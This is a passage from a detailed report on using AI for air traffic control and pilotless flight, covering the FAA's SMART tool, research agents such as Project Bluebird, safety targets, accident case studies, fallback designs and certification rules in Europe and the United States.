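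On 10 November, the FAA announced that it was expanding SMART to all 22 en route centres, which handle high-altitude traffic across the country. The announcement came 50 days into a 90-day evaluation that the lawmakers had expected the agency to finish first. Officials said that testing and training came before the expansion (Davis, *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*), but the announcement did not address the lawmakers' questions (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*).

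The FAA credits SMART with helping to reroute 180 flights by then, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each. That is fewer than four of the more than 44,000 flights the system handles each day. The averages cover only the rerouted flights, so they exclude any delays the changes may have caused to other flights.

Three days after the announcement, a telecommunications failure stopped departures across the United States for about four hours. The FAA ruled out SMART as the cause (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*). In its preliminary analysis, the agency attributed the failure to a faulty router installation, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*.

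Even years of success with SMART would be weak evidence for automatic separation. Predicting to within a minute when an aircraft will reach a point on its route is excellent for planning, but at 450 knots an aircraft covers 7.5 nautical miles in that minute, more than the usual five-mile minimum between aircraft. The FAA also measures SMART's success in minutes and gallons, and a rare near collision would hardly change either average. SMART's record could still show whether its data feeds and weather forecasts, which an automatic controller would also need, are reliable.

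### Speech, cameras and conflict warnings

Controllers give most of their instructions by voice, so software that checks or replaces them has to understand speech over the radio. Researchers usually report a word error rate, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. *Automatic Speech Recognition Benchmark for Air-Traffic Communications* (Zuluaga-Gomez and colleagues, 2020) reports an average error rate of 7.75% on four test sets, using recognisers trained on more than 170 hours of control speech. *Whisper-ATC* (Van Doorn, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports results for an adapted version of a general speech model from OpenAI. Its error rate was 1.17% on clear recordings of controllers in simulations, but 13.5% on real radio traffic.

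If errors were independent, a 12-word instruction would contain at least one error about 13% of the time at the lower rate and 82% of the time at the higher one. But errors cluster in noisy transmissions, so more instructions would be error-free than these figures imply. Many errors are also harmless, but a missed "good morning" counts the same as a wrong digit in an altitude, so an applicant would need separate error rates for call signs, altitudes and headings.

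Speech recognition is easier to justify as a check on the controller's hearing than as a replacement for it. If a pilot repeats an altitude incorrectly, the controller may not notice. Software that catches half of these missed mistakes would make flying safer, as long as it doesn't raise so many false alarms that controllers ignore it. If the same software replaced the controller's hearing, nothing else on the ground would catch the half it missed.

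Digital towers replace the view from the window with camera images, so a controller can work many miles from the runway. London City Airport has operated this way since 2021. The cameras don't automate any decisions, but software can recognise aircraft in the images. A system from Searidge Technologies, a company owned by the British air traffic provider NATS, tracks aircraft leaving the runway at Heathrow and monitors which gates are occupied at Fort Lauderdale (Eadicicco, 2025, *America is grappling with an air traffic controller shortage. Can AI help?*).

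These are real deployments, but the tasks are narrow. At Heathrow, the software helps establish whether an aircraft has left the runway, and the controller decides whether the next one may land. The dangerous error is to report a runway as clear when it isn't, and an airport's use of the system doesn't show how often that happens.

Conflict detection, which means predicting when two aircraft will come closer together than the separation minimum, is nearer to the controller's main task. Conventional software already does this. Since 2011, NATS controllers have used iFACTS, a tool that projects flights up to 18 minutes ahead. The FAA is working towards a system that would use AI to predict conflicts and recommend solutions. In November 2025, Michael McCormick, who teaches air traffic management at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, told CNN that the system was still years from testing.

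### Project Bluebird

Project Bluebird, a research partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, is developing AI agents that make the controller's decisions themselves. It began in 2021 with the aim of eventually running silent trials on live traffic.

The team first built a digital twin, a simulation of the en route airspace that controllers manage from the London centre. It combines recorded and live flight data with a probabilistic model of how aircraft perform. Two airliners of the same type may climb at different rates after the same instruction, because they carry different loads and their crews respond at different speeds. The twin therefore produces a range of possible paths. An agent trained on a single average climb might direct one aircraft to climb through another's altitude and detect too late that it was climbing slowly.

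The twin can run up to 200 times faster than real time, so a day of traffic takes about seven minutes at top speed. Recorded traffic contains few unresolved conflicts because human controllers had already dealt with them. To create a fair test, the simulation has to remove the controllers' instructions and estimate where each aircraft would have gone without them. Errors in that estimate change how difficult the test is.

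One of the agents, Mallard, uses rules rather than machine learning to search for a plan, choosing among fixed routes and altitudes. It then tests the plan in the digital twin with different winds and pilot delays. In early tests, Mallard resolved conflicts in simplified scenarios, and its plans resembled those of experienced controllers. Engineers can trace why it rejected a plan, which they can't do with a neural network.

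Bluebird's most useful contribution may be the way it tests AI agents. The team gives them simulator exercises from the regulator-approved course for trainee controllers, and qualified instructors judge the results. The instructors can assess whether a plan was sensible and orderly as well as whether the aircraft stayed apart. Most research on automatic control includes no comparison with human standards.

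A pass would still prove less about an agent than about a person. Trainees who pass then train at length under supervision with live traffic before they work alone. Examiners can also assume that a human candidate understands what an emergency is and will ask for help when confused. They designed the exercises to find the mistakes that people make, and an agent may make others. By the rule of three, 30 varied exercises without a loss of separation would only show that the agent fails in fewer than about one in ten such exercises.

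### Controllers trained by reinforcement learning

In *Autonomous Air Traffic Controller*, Brittain and Wei (2019) trained a network to keep aircraft apart where routes cross or merge. Each simulated aircraft used a copy of the network, which received the aircraft's position and speed and information about its neighbours. Every few seconds, the network output a command to slow down, speed up or hold speed. Training penalised the network heavily if two aircraft came within three nautical miles of each other, and less heavily if they were close but outside that distance.

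In runs with up to 30 aircraft, the network resolved 99.97% of conflicts at crossing points and 100% at merging points. No human controllers took part, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done better with the same traffic.

At that success rate, three conflicts in every 10,000 go unresolved. A busy centre with 1,000 conflicts a day (an invented figure) would lose separation about once every three days, and a human controller who lost separation that often would not keep the job. Most of those events would not end in a collision, because three miles leaves some margin and the crews have collision avoidance systems.

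The simulation was also simpler than real air traffic control. The aircraft stayed at one altitude on fixed routes, and the network could change only their speeds. This made the problem harder in one respect, because a real controller could also have turned aircraft or changed their altitude. But the aircraft obeyed at once, and no pilot misheard an instruction, refused it because of a storm or declared an emergency. The result is therefore good evidence that a network can learn to coordinate dense traffic, but it shows little about how the network would cope with pilots.

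### Language models as controllers

Language models are attractive for air traffic control because they can read and write the instructions a pilot would use. In *Automatic Control with Human-Like Reasoning*, Andriuškevičius and Sun (2024) connected language models to an air traffic simulator. The model received traffic information as text, used software tools to check for conflicts and send commands, and could consult a library of lessons from earlier attempts. The best configurations solved all but one of 120 imminent conflicts involving up to four aircraft.

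One failure in 120 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 4%. This estimate assumes the configuration was chosen in advance, because if researchers try several and report the best, its score partly reflects luck. Four aircraft is also light traffic, and the experiment included no comparison with human controllers on the same conflicts.

Because language models have improved a great deal since 2024, this one failure is a poor guide to what the best models could do now. But a better model would not remove the main difficulties. A controller needs an answer within seconds every time, while a model may take longer on an unusual problem, when a delay does the most harm. A model can also generate an explanation of its instruction, which a reviewer may find reassuring, but the explanation need not match how the model produced the instruction.

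These models may be useful sooner for writing tests than for controlling aircraft. *AirTrafficGen* (2025), also from Bluebird researchers, used them to generate traffic scenarios from a description of the airspace. A poor scenario wastes an examiner's time, but someone can check it before using it. If the model is the controller, no one can check its instructions before they reach the aircraft.

### Staff shortages and the controllers' objections

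The FAA is thousands of certified controllers short, and many of its current controllers work compulsory overtime on gruelling schedules. Tired people make more mistakes. The FAA also expects airlines, cargo carriers and operators of new kinds of aircraft to compete for the same airspace. Automating some of the work could reduce fatigue and let controllers handle more traffic.

None of the tools now in service does much of this. Dave Riley, a former FAA controller, told NPR that SMART is "a step in the right direction" but would not solve the staffing shortage. It may ease the busiest hours, but someone still has to control every open block of airspace.

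Automation reduces the number of controllers needed only if each one can handle more aircraft. Suppose a region has 60 aircraft and one controller can safely manage 15, so the region needs four controllers. If software takes over enough routine work for each to manage 20, three are enough. But if the software stops, each of the three has five more aircraft than one person can safely manage, and the fourth controller, who could have taken the extra 15, is no longer there. The employer can't quickly restore the fourth position, because training a controller takes years.

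Controllers' objections are mostly about emergencies. Ross Sagun, a former pilot and controller, told CNN that stress in the voice of a pilot or colleague is a key sign that something is wrong, and that it is unclear whether AI can detect it. Even if software learned to recognise stress, it would still have to work out what help the pilot needs. After US Airways Flight 1549 lost both engines in 2009, the New York controller stopped departures at LaGuardia and offered the crew a runway there. When they said they couldn't reach it, he arranged one at Teterboro within seconds.

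This example supports both sides. A computer could have listed every runway within gliding distance faster than any person, and might have immediately ruled out Teterboro as too far. The controller understood a few hurried words, dropped his normal priorities and persuaded other people to clear a runway. Experiments with four aircraft, or with 30 that always follow instructions, do not test any of those abilities.

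Neither the union nor the software companies have measured how often controllers prevent an accident by improvising. Researchers could compare AI agents with ordinary working controllers in Bluebird's digital twin, which would be fairer than relying on opinions. They could give both groups the same busy traffic with unannounced emergencies, and have instructors score the recordings without knowing which were the AI's.

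## Proving that an AI controller keeps aircraft apart, and what happens when it stops

An AI pilot flies one aircraft, so an applicant can list that aircraft's systems and work out what happens if each fails. An AI controller has no single vehicle to certify. It would depend on radars, radios and telephone lines that other companies built, and it might direct hundreds of aircraft from dozens of airlines. An autopilot failure affects one crew, but a failure of the software that keeps aircraft apart would leave every crew in the region without a controller at the same moment, and none of them could see enough of the traffic to take over.

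### Rules for equipment on the ground

A European air traffic service provider must use approved equipment and get approval for the changed control centre. Under Regulation 2023/1768, EASA certifies the equipment that controllers use to talk to pilots or keep aircraft apart. For radars and navigation aids, an approved manufacturer can declare that its design complies. Regulation 2023/1769 sets the conditions for approving those manufacturers.

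An AI controller would need a certificate from EASA. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA's plan for its AI rules, lists both regulations among those the agency intends to amend, so an applicant can't yet know everything a certificate would require.

Even if the software is certified, each provider has to make the safety argument for its own airspace and revise it when the routes change. A program might work well in a centre where most flights cruise straight through but fail in one where they climb and descend across each other's paths.

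### Safety targets for air traffic

Under Europe's overall limit, air traffic management should directly contribute to no more than 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ accidents per flight hour, or about one in 65 million hours. European states and service providers use this figure to define their own targets, according to *Quantitative Safety Levels*. Such figures come from the accident record. *A Method for States to Determine National ATM Safety Minima*, a guide from the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, starts with the number of accidents a year to which air traffic management directly contributed, then takes account of the expected flight hours.

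The figure is a benchmark, not a legal limit for any one system. The EU regulation now in force lets each provider choose measurable safety criteria for a change, but the provider must justify them. SESAR, the European programme for modernising air traffic management, has a more demanding aim: the yearly number of fatal accidents that air traffic management contributes to should not rise, however much traffic grows. If AI controllers let twice as many aircraft fly, the rate of these accidents per flight hour would have to halve.

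The FAA's air traffic staff rate each individual hazard for severity and likelihood. A catastrophic hazard has to be extremely improbable, which means less than about once in a billion operations or operating hours. Even then, the FAA treats the risk as high if a single failure or a common cause could produce the catastrophe. Identical AI software in every sector (the airspace that one controller handles) would be a common cause.

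Suppose a centre has 200 aircraft in its airspace on average, day and night. They fly about 1.75 million hours a year, so the European figure allows one accident in about 37 years. By the rule of three, a trial at that centre would have to run for about 110 years without an accident to show with 95% confidence that the accident rate is no higher than the figure. If assessors divide the figure equally among 100 hazards, as some European providers have assumed, each hazard may cause one accident in about 3,700 years.

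### What the applicant has to establish

The safety argument must show five things. The system must make correct separation decisions, and pilots must understand and follow them. The safety nets must work even when the system is wrong. The system must cope with emergencies and with aircraft that lack the usual equipment. Aircraft must also stay safe if the system stops.

For separation decisions, testers can count losses of separation, which are far more common than collisions. If one loss in 10,000 ended in a collision (an invented figure), the centre in the example could have about 270 losses a year and still meet the target. But any such ratio would come from data on human controllers, who often notice that two aircraft are too close and correct it. A network that misjudged a conflict might keep both aircraft on course until they collided, so a larger share of its losses could be fatal.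 The applicant therefore needs to know how often separation was lost, how close the aircraft came, and what prevented a collision.

Emergencies are harder to test because the system can't decline to handle them. An airline can keep an aircraft on the ground if the weather is outside a landing function's operational design domain, but a controller has to deal with any aircraft already in the air, including one that has lost its radio, transponder or ability to hold altitude. An applicant might have the AI pass such flights to a person, who would then guide one aircraft through traffic that the AI directs. The design would have to specify whether the person or the AI moves the other aircraft out of the way.

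### The Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter and a regional jet collided beside Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) is the most detailed recent account of how the human system that AI would replace can fail.

One controller was handling both the helicopters and the aircraft using the runways. The helicopter crew reported the jet in sight and asked for visual separation, in which pilots keep clear of another aircraft by watching it. The controller approved the request. The NTSB found that the crew had not positively identified the jet.

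Twenty seconds before the collision, the controller asked the crew again whether they had the jet in sight and told them to pass behind it. One of the helicopter's pilots pressed the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds while the controller was speaking, which blocked the words "pass behind". The crew again said they had the jet in sight, and the controller again approved visual separation.

The controller's instruction was sensible, but the crew never heard it. An AI controller would need to have pilots repeat the critical words and treat any other reply as a failed message. It would also have to speak early enough to try again, because 20 seconds leaves little time to do so.

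Software might well have done better that night, since working two combined positions would not have tired it and it could have alerted both crews. The tower gave no such alerts, and the NTSB found that they could have led the crews to avoid the collision. But the first cause the board listed was the FAA's placement of a helicopter route close to a runway approach. The FAA had not reviewed the route regularly or acted on recommendations to reduce the risk, and the system relied too much on visual separation to keep traffic moving. An AI controller working under the same rules would have had to work with the same route. If its developers had trained it on recordings from the tower, it might also have learned to approve visual separation routinely.

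The collision also exposed a gap in the aircraft's collision avoidance equipment. The jet's TCAS worked as designed, but it doesn't tell pilots to climb or descend so close to the ground, and the helicopter had no integrated collision avoidance system. In the NTSB's simulations, equipping the jet with a version of ACAS X modified to give instructions at lower altitudes reduced the risk of collision by more than 90%. That improvement doesn't require replacing any controllers. A fair test would therefore compare an AI controller with a properly staffed tower and the best available warning systems, rather than with the tower as it was that night.

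### Überlingen: two instructions that contradicted each other

On 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 airliner were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. He was alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, and was paying more attention to a third aircraft about to land elsewhere.

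According to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's accident investigators, technical work that night had put the radar system into a fallback mode. This left the conflict alert on the Zurich controller's screen off, with no indication on the screen that it was off. The direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres were also out of service. A controller in Karlsruhe received a conflict alert about two minutes before the collision and tried to warn Zurich, but could not get through.

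The Zurich controller noticed the conflict 43 seconds before the aircraft met and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, and the Tupolev's crew kept following the controller. He repeated his instruction because he did not know about the TCAS instructions. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

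The BFU found that the rules for TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev operator's manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction, but its description of the system gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. The investigators recommended that international rules require pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller tells them otherwise. The rules now require this, but not every crew has complied. A news summary that Squawk7777 (2013) copied to a pilots' forum describes a near collision in Switzerland in 2011 in which a crew followed TCAS at first but then obeyed the controller. The aircraft passed within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally.

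An AI controller therefore has to receive immediate notice of any TCAS instruction and stop giving altitude instructions to the aircraft involved. It can't rely on the crew to report the TCAS instruction. The Boeing's crew took 23 seconds to report theirs, partly because the frequency was busy, and the controller missed the message. Aircraft can send this information to the ground automatically, but the applicant would have to show what happens if an aircraft or control centre lacks the equipment.

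The conflict alert also needs to be independent of the system it checks. In Zurich, one maintenance job degraded the controller's radar and turned off his visual warning. If an AI controller and the conflict alert used the same program to combine radar tracks, one error could cause both to miss a conflict.

### Eighty seconds to take over

Suppose an AI controller stops while two aircraft are flying head-on at the same altitude, 20 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots, or 15 miles a minute. They would fall below the usual minimum separation of five miles after 60 seconds and meet after 80. Airliners flying in opposite directions normally use different altitudes, so this would mostly happen while one was climbing or descending through the other's altitude.

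The timings from Überlingen give an idea of how long a rescue takes. The controller's first instruction lasted almost eight seconds. The Boeing's crew responded to TCAS in about two seconds and took another 12 to reach a descent rate of 1,500 feet per minute. Including those 12 seconds, an aircraft descending this way needs about 46 seconds to lose 1,000 feet. The instruction, response and descent together take about 56 seconds.

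A person who takes over therefore has four seconds to notice the failure, find the two aircraft and choose an instruction that will put them 1,000 feet apart vertically before they lose separation. If they only need to be 1,000 feet apart when they meet, the person has 24 seconds. Telling one aircraft to descend and then immediately telling the other to climb adds about 16 seconds in each case, as long as both crews understand the first time.

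A person who acts late could easily tell an aircraft to do the opposite of its TCAS instruction, as happened at Überlingen. In this example, TCAS would probably give its instructions about 45 seconds after the AI stopped, when someone who had needed 40 seconds to understand the situation would be speaking.

Four seconds would be short even for a controller who had been directing the traffic. Metzger and Parasuraman found that controllers who only monitor traffic are worse at detecting conflicts, and someone called in from another room would know nothing about the traffic. An alarm could show the two aircraft and suggest a manoeuvre. But if the alarm can do that reliably, the person adds little and delays the instruction by the eight seconds it takes to speak.

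Taking over when the AI stops becomes much harder for a controller once the AI has raised traffic above what a person can handle. If a controller can manage 15 aircraft and the AI has been managing 30, the number of pairs that could conflict rises from 105 to 435. The radio is also a limit, because only one person can speak on a frequency at a time. If each instruction and reply takes 12 seconds, speaking to all 30 crews once takes six minutes, however skilled the controller is. After such an increase, a person is therefore no longer a fallback for the whole sector.

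A designer could require the AI to leave the traffic in a safe state after every instruction. For example, all the aircraft might have to stay apart for the next ten minutes even if nobody spoke to them again. The two head-on aircraft would then need different altitudes or separate paths while they were still more than 150 miles apart. This would reduce capacity somewhat, because the AI could no longer let aircraft approach each other and sort out the conflict later. The ten minutes of separation would also depend on every crew flying as cleared, without turning to avoid a storm.

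### August 2023: one flight plan stops two systems

On 28 August 2023, a flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris stopped both the British system that prepares flight data for controllers and its backup. The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), commissioned by the UK Civil Aviation Authority, explains how this happened.

The flight plan was valid. It contained a waypoint in North Dakota with the code DVL, and the European network that distributes flight plans had added another DVL, at Deauville in France. When the software searched for the point where the flight would leave British airspace, it found the right code in the original plan but matched it to the American waypoint, which the aircraft would pass long before reaching Britain. This placed the flight's exit from British airspace before its entry, so the software shut itself down to avoid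 sending false data to controllers. The backup ran the same software on the same plan and also shut down. Both had stopped within about 20 seconds.

The designers had foreseen duplicate waypoint codes, but the programmers left out the logic to handle them. NATS had processed more than 15 million flight plans without this problem. By the rule of three, that record supports a claim that the failure rate was at most one in five million plans, which is consistent with the later failure.

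Staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, compared with the usual 800 in busy periods. NATS and Eurocontrol limited traffic to 360 flights an hour, then to 30 two hours later. Engineers took more than four hours to find the fault, partly because the bad plan returned to the front of the queue whenever they reconnected the system. The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, but the CAA's panel found no reports of safety incidents as a direct result.

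Shutting down the NATS system was safe because controllers still had up to four hours of stored flight data and could still see and speak to the aircraft. An AI controller has no comparable backup. If it stops because an input makes no sense, the head-on aircraft have 80 seconds. It therefore needs to set aside the strange input and keep separating the other aircraft, which is hard to do safely if it can't tell whether the problem affects one flight or all of them. NATS gave that uncertainty as a reason for letting its system shut down.

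### September 2026: a cut cable

On 21 September 2026, the day the FAA launched its SMART planning tool, a circuit failed at the Philadelphia facility that also handles Newark's traffic. According to NPR, officials tried to switch to the backup line and found that a construction crew had accidentally cut it. About 9,500 US flights were late or cancelled, and no airline flights arrived at Newark for about eight hours (Travel Noire's *How A Cut Fiber-Optic Cable Helped Disrupt Thousands Of Flights Across America* relays the figures).

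In April 2025, controllers in Philadelphia lost radar and communications for 90 seconds, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *What happened the last time the FAA grounded all departing flights* (2026). Two aircraft flying head-on could meet in less time than that. A better algorithm would not have helped, because an AI controller can't see aircraft without radar data or direct them without a radio. A human standby in the same building would have the same problem.

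Two separate cables do not always prevent a failure, as the nationwide stoppage on 13 November showed. MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) reports that FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told Congress a technician had forced through the installation of a router on a flawed fibre line, which set off a flood of messages on a backup copper line. The flood made radar and communications unstable at 17 of the 22 en route centres. The contractor, L3Harris, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router.

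Nearly 3,500 aircraft were in the air when a network failure led the FAA to stop departures. Controllers and pilots landed them using the radios and radar that still worked, according to Military Aerospace's *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. An applicant should test an AI controller under the same conditions, with some frequencies dead and radar tracks intermittent. If the AI runs in a distant data centre, its own connection can also fail.

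### Comparing the fallbacks

| Fallback | What it can protect against | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Spare human capacity | The AI stops or gives bad instructions | Too much traffic, too little time, or no working radio |
| A dissimilar second system | A fault in the first system's software | Faults in data, power or radio links that both use |
| Wider spacing | Short interruptions and slow reactions | Long failures, or aircraft that are already close |
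| Separation by the aircraft themselves | Loss of the whole ground system | Unequipped aircraft, false satellite positions, busy airspace near airports |

Keeping spare staff is expensive even for work simpler than air traffic control. NATS estimated that entering flight plans by hand at 80% of the automatic rate would take about 200 more staff, at £10.75 million a year, and would lead to more errors. The review panel accepted that hiring them was not justified. Spare controllers would need much longer training than data entry staff. They would also need regular practice with live traffic to stay competent, so they would have to do some of the AI's work.

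A second system helps only if it differs enough from the first. NATS uses different software in the backups for its most safety-critical systems, such as radio and radar, but not for flight plans, mainly because of the cost. Two networks trained on the same recorded traffic could fail in the same unusual situation. A better backup might be a simple, rule-based program that only has to keep aircraft apart while they leave the area. It could ignore delays and fuel use, so engineers would have less to verify. It would still have to take over the traffic as the first system left it, including any conflict that made that system fail.

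Wider spacing adds only seconds when aircraft are closing fast. In Zurich, the fallback mode raised the minimum from five to seven nautical miles, which added about ten seconds at the speed those aircraft were closing. Doubling the minimum from five to ten miles gives the head-on aircraft in the example another 20 seconds. The wider spacing also has to be in place before the failure, because limiting departures afterward doesn't help with aircraft that have already taken off.

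The aircraft could also keep themselves apart, using the positions they broadcast to each other. This is the only option in the table that could still work if the entire ground network failed. But each crew or onboard computer would need to know what the others intended to do, and one satellite spoofer could mislead many of them at once. TCAS can't do this, because it acts only in the last seconds and doesn't plan a route through traffic. The Washington collision shows the risk of relying on pilots to keep apart by sight alone.

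Combining the AI's last instructions with a backup looks more promising. Suppose 30 aircraft are in a sector, each takes 15 minutes to cross it, and the backup can manage 15. If no more aircraft enter, half of them will leave in about seven and a half minutes. The AI's last instructions must keep all 30 apart for that long, with some margin for crews who turn or climb differently than predicted. The backup can then direct the rest.

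This works only if the neighbouring sectors can accept the aircraft that leave. If those sectors run the same AI and it has stopped there too, they cannot take the aircraft, and the backup has to handle the whole region's traffic until enough of it has landed. The provider therefore has to limit traffic to what the backup can handle across the region, even if the AI could normally manage twice as many aircraft.

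## Getting approval, introducing the system in stages and watching it in service

Neither Europe nor the United States has finished rules for an AI pilot or an AI controller. For now, an applicant has to agree with the authority on what evidence would be enough for each project. A type certificate would be one of several permissions needed before an aircraft could carry passengers without a pilot.

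### Europe: from the AI Act to aviation rules

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, covering risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. These requirements apply to aircraft only indirectly. Article 108 amends the EU's main aviation law so that the European Commission must take them into account when it writes aviation rules for AI used as a safety component. Manufacturers therefore still apply to EASA for approval.

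EASA published its first proposal for such rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It covers AI at Levels 1 and 2, which assists people or works under their supervision. According to Unmanned Airspace, the proposal includes supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning and generative AI for later. An applicant would have to define the operational domain, show that the data represent it, assess the hazards and plan how to monitor the system in service. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary for drone operators, describes five hazard classes, from H1 for deaths to H5 for no effect, and assurance levels that depend on the risk.

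The exclusions are more important for anyone who wants to replace a pilot. According to 120magl, the proposal leaves out systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that keep learning in operation. EASA told Halldale that it was deliberately limiting how critical an AI system may be at first. The proposal therefore excludes a landing function with nobody to take over, both because its failure could be catastrophic and because it belongs to Level 3.

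Public comments on EASA's first proposal closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet published its responses and that a second proposal was still to come. Bailey's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* had reported that EASA planned the second proposal for 2026. That proposal is supposed to connect the general requirements for AI to the existing rules for aircraft, operations, licences and air traffic control. Without it, applicants can read the general requirements but not how a particular certificate would depend on them.

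The EU also amended the AI Act in 2026, through Regulation 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July and changes the main aviation regulation as well, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*. Matheson's *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for high-risk AI built into regulated products. The Act's requirements reach aircraft through aviation rules that EASA and the Commission have yet to finish, so they won't necessarily start to bind aircraft designs on that date.

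The Commission's original proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), would also have made it possible to extend the AI Act's provisions for real-world testing to products under sectoral rules, including aircraft. An aircraft tested this way would still need an aviation permit to fly.

### Special conditions in the meantime

EASA can already approve a machine-learning component through a special condition. It wrote one in April 2022, after applicants proposed putting neural networks in small aeroplanes. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) explains that the existing rules for these aircraft did not adequately cover explainability or ethics.

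Under the condition, the applicant must meet every applicable objective in EASA's first concept paper on machine learning and plan the development accordingly. This makes the paper's guidance mandatory for the project. It also means the evidence can be no better defined than it is in the paper, which covered only AI that assists a person.

CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that Guillaume Soudain, EASA's AI programme manager, said the agency was updating special conditions for large aeroplanes and might certify an AI-based traffic detection system early in 2026. That was a forecast, and the system would only help a crew see other aircraft.

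### The United States, and permissions beyond the type certificate

In the United States, an applicant should tell the FAA about a learned component at the start of a project. The FAA can write special conditions, as EASA does, and it normally publishes them for comment. It settles many other questions in issue papers, which usually stay between the FAA and the applicant. Keeping these papers private protects trade secrets, but it makes it hard for outsiders to check what evidence the FAA accepted and for later applicants to learn from it.

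Telling the FAA about a network late could be expensive. If the manufacturer has already chosen its sensors, the FAA may ask for an independent monitor that the aircraft has no room or power for.

When the FAA certifies an airliner, it decides how many crew members the workload requires. Its operating rules for airlines separately require at least two pilots, whatever the certificate says. A manufacturer could therefore win approval for a cockpit that one person can operate, but US airlines would still need two pilots to fly it until the FAA changed the operating rule.

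A flight with nobody in the cockpit needs more permissions still:

| Permission | What the applicant or operator must settle |
|---|---|
| Operating certificate | Who carries out the captain's legal duties, and who decides that a flight may leave |
| Qualification of remote staff | What a supervisor must know, and how many aircraft one person may handle |
| Access to airspace | What replaces a pilot's duty to see and avoid other aircraft |
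| Radio spectrum | Which protected frequencies carry the control link |
| Consent of other countries | Special authorisation from each country the flight crosses, which the Chicago Convention of 1944 requires for pilotless aircraft |

The last one could hold up an international airline even after its own authority had approved everything else. Regulators also find it hard to harmonise their rules on AI. Warwick, in *EASA Takes New Path To Certifying Safety-Critical AI For Aviation*, attributes this to their very different rulemaking processes.

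### What each stage can prove

Companies usually propose to start with emergencies or cargo, then let people on the ground supervise several aircraft, and carry passengers last. This order limits the harm from early mistakes, but a good record at one stage may be weak evidence that the next will be safe.

An emergency system can save lives without being very reliable. If the only pilot is unconscious, a system that crashed on one landing in 100 would still save 99 of every 100 flights that would otherwise be lost. But an airline that used the same system for all of its 1,000 landings a day would lose about ten aircraft daily. Designers also have to prevent an emergency system from taking over normal flights by mistake, because these are far more common than emergencies.

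Cargo flights remove the risk to passengers, but a cargo aircraft can still hit an airliner or a house. They also build up a safety record slowly. A fleet of 100 small cargo aircraft, each making four flights a day, would complete 146,000 flights a year. By the rule of three, a year without a fatal accident would show only that the rate is below about 20 per million flights. To show that the rate is no worse than the 2025 airliner rate of 0.09 per million, the fleet would need to fly for about 228 years without a fatal accident. A year of cargo flights is still worthwhile because it would reveal frequent faults, but it can't justify putting passengers on board.

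Remote supervision makes the safety record harder to interpret. Suppose supervisors intervene once in 1,000 flights, and a tenth of those interventions prevent an accident. The record may show no accidents even though, without the supervisors, there would be one in every 10,000 flights. The operator has to investigate each intervention and count it as a failure unless a reconstruction shows that the flight would have been safe anyway. The record also becomes harder to interpret whenever the operator gives each supervisor more aircraft, because the earlier flights were supervised by people who had more time for each one.

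### Three systems that have already flown

The FAA first certified Autoland, Garmin's emergency landing system, in 2020 on a small turboprop. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself if the pilot stops responding. It chooses an airport using weather, fuel, terrain and runway data, broadcasts its intentions by radio, lands and stops the engine. In its public descriptions, Garmin does not attribute any of this safety-critical work to a learned component. Autoland doesn't look for obstacles on the runway, so it relies on controllers and other pilots to keep the runway clear.

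The system's first complete use in a real emergency was on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. According to the operator, the two pilots put on oxygen masks, the system engaged automatically, and they chose to let it land the aircraft near Denver. An automatic radio message reported an incapacitated pilot, although both were conscious. The landing is good evidence that the whole sequence can work outside a test programme. But the pilots could have taken over, so it isn't an example of the system rescuing people who had no other way to land.

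China has gone further in removing the pilot. In October 2023, its aviation authority certified the EHang EH216-S, an electric aircraft with 16 propellers, two passenger seats and no pilot. In March 2025, it gave two companies certificates to operate passenger flights. The aircraft follows planned routes while staff watch from a ground control centre. EHang likewise hasn't publicly identified a machine-learning component that does the safety-critical work.

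EHang mostly reduced what a pilot would have to do. On a short flight over a known route, staff can check the weather beforehand, and few decisions about diversions are needed. Those decisions are unavoidable when an airliner crosses an ocean. The approval shows that an authority will allow passenger flights without a pilot under narrow conditions, but it is weak evidence that AI can handle all of a pilot's duties.

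The US company Reliable Robotics is automating the Cessna Caravan, a single-engine aircraft that often carries cargo. The FAA accepted its certification plan in 2023, and that November a Caravan flew in California with nobody on board while a pilot supervised remotely. According to the company, the plan uses existing rules, with no special conditions or exemptions. At the end of 2025 the company was still working towards certification. It plans to extend conventional autopilot and navigation equipment, and has not publicly said that it will give a machine-learning component any safety-critical task.

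None of the three is a precedent for a machine-learned controller, because all of them use software whose rules engineers can read, and in two of them someone on the ground watches the flight.

### Noticing that something has changed

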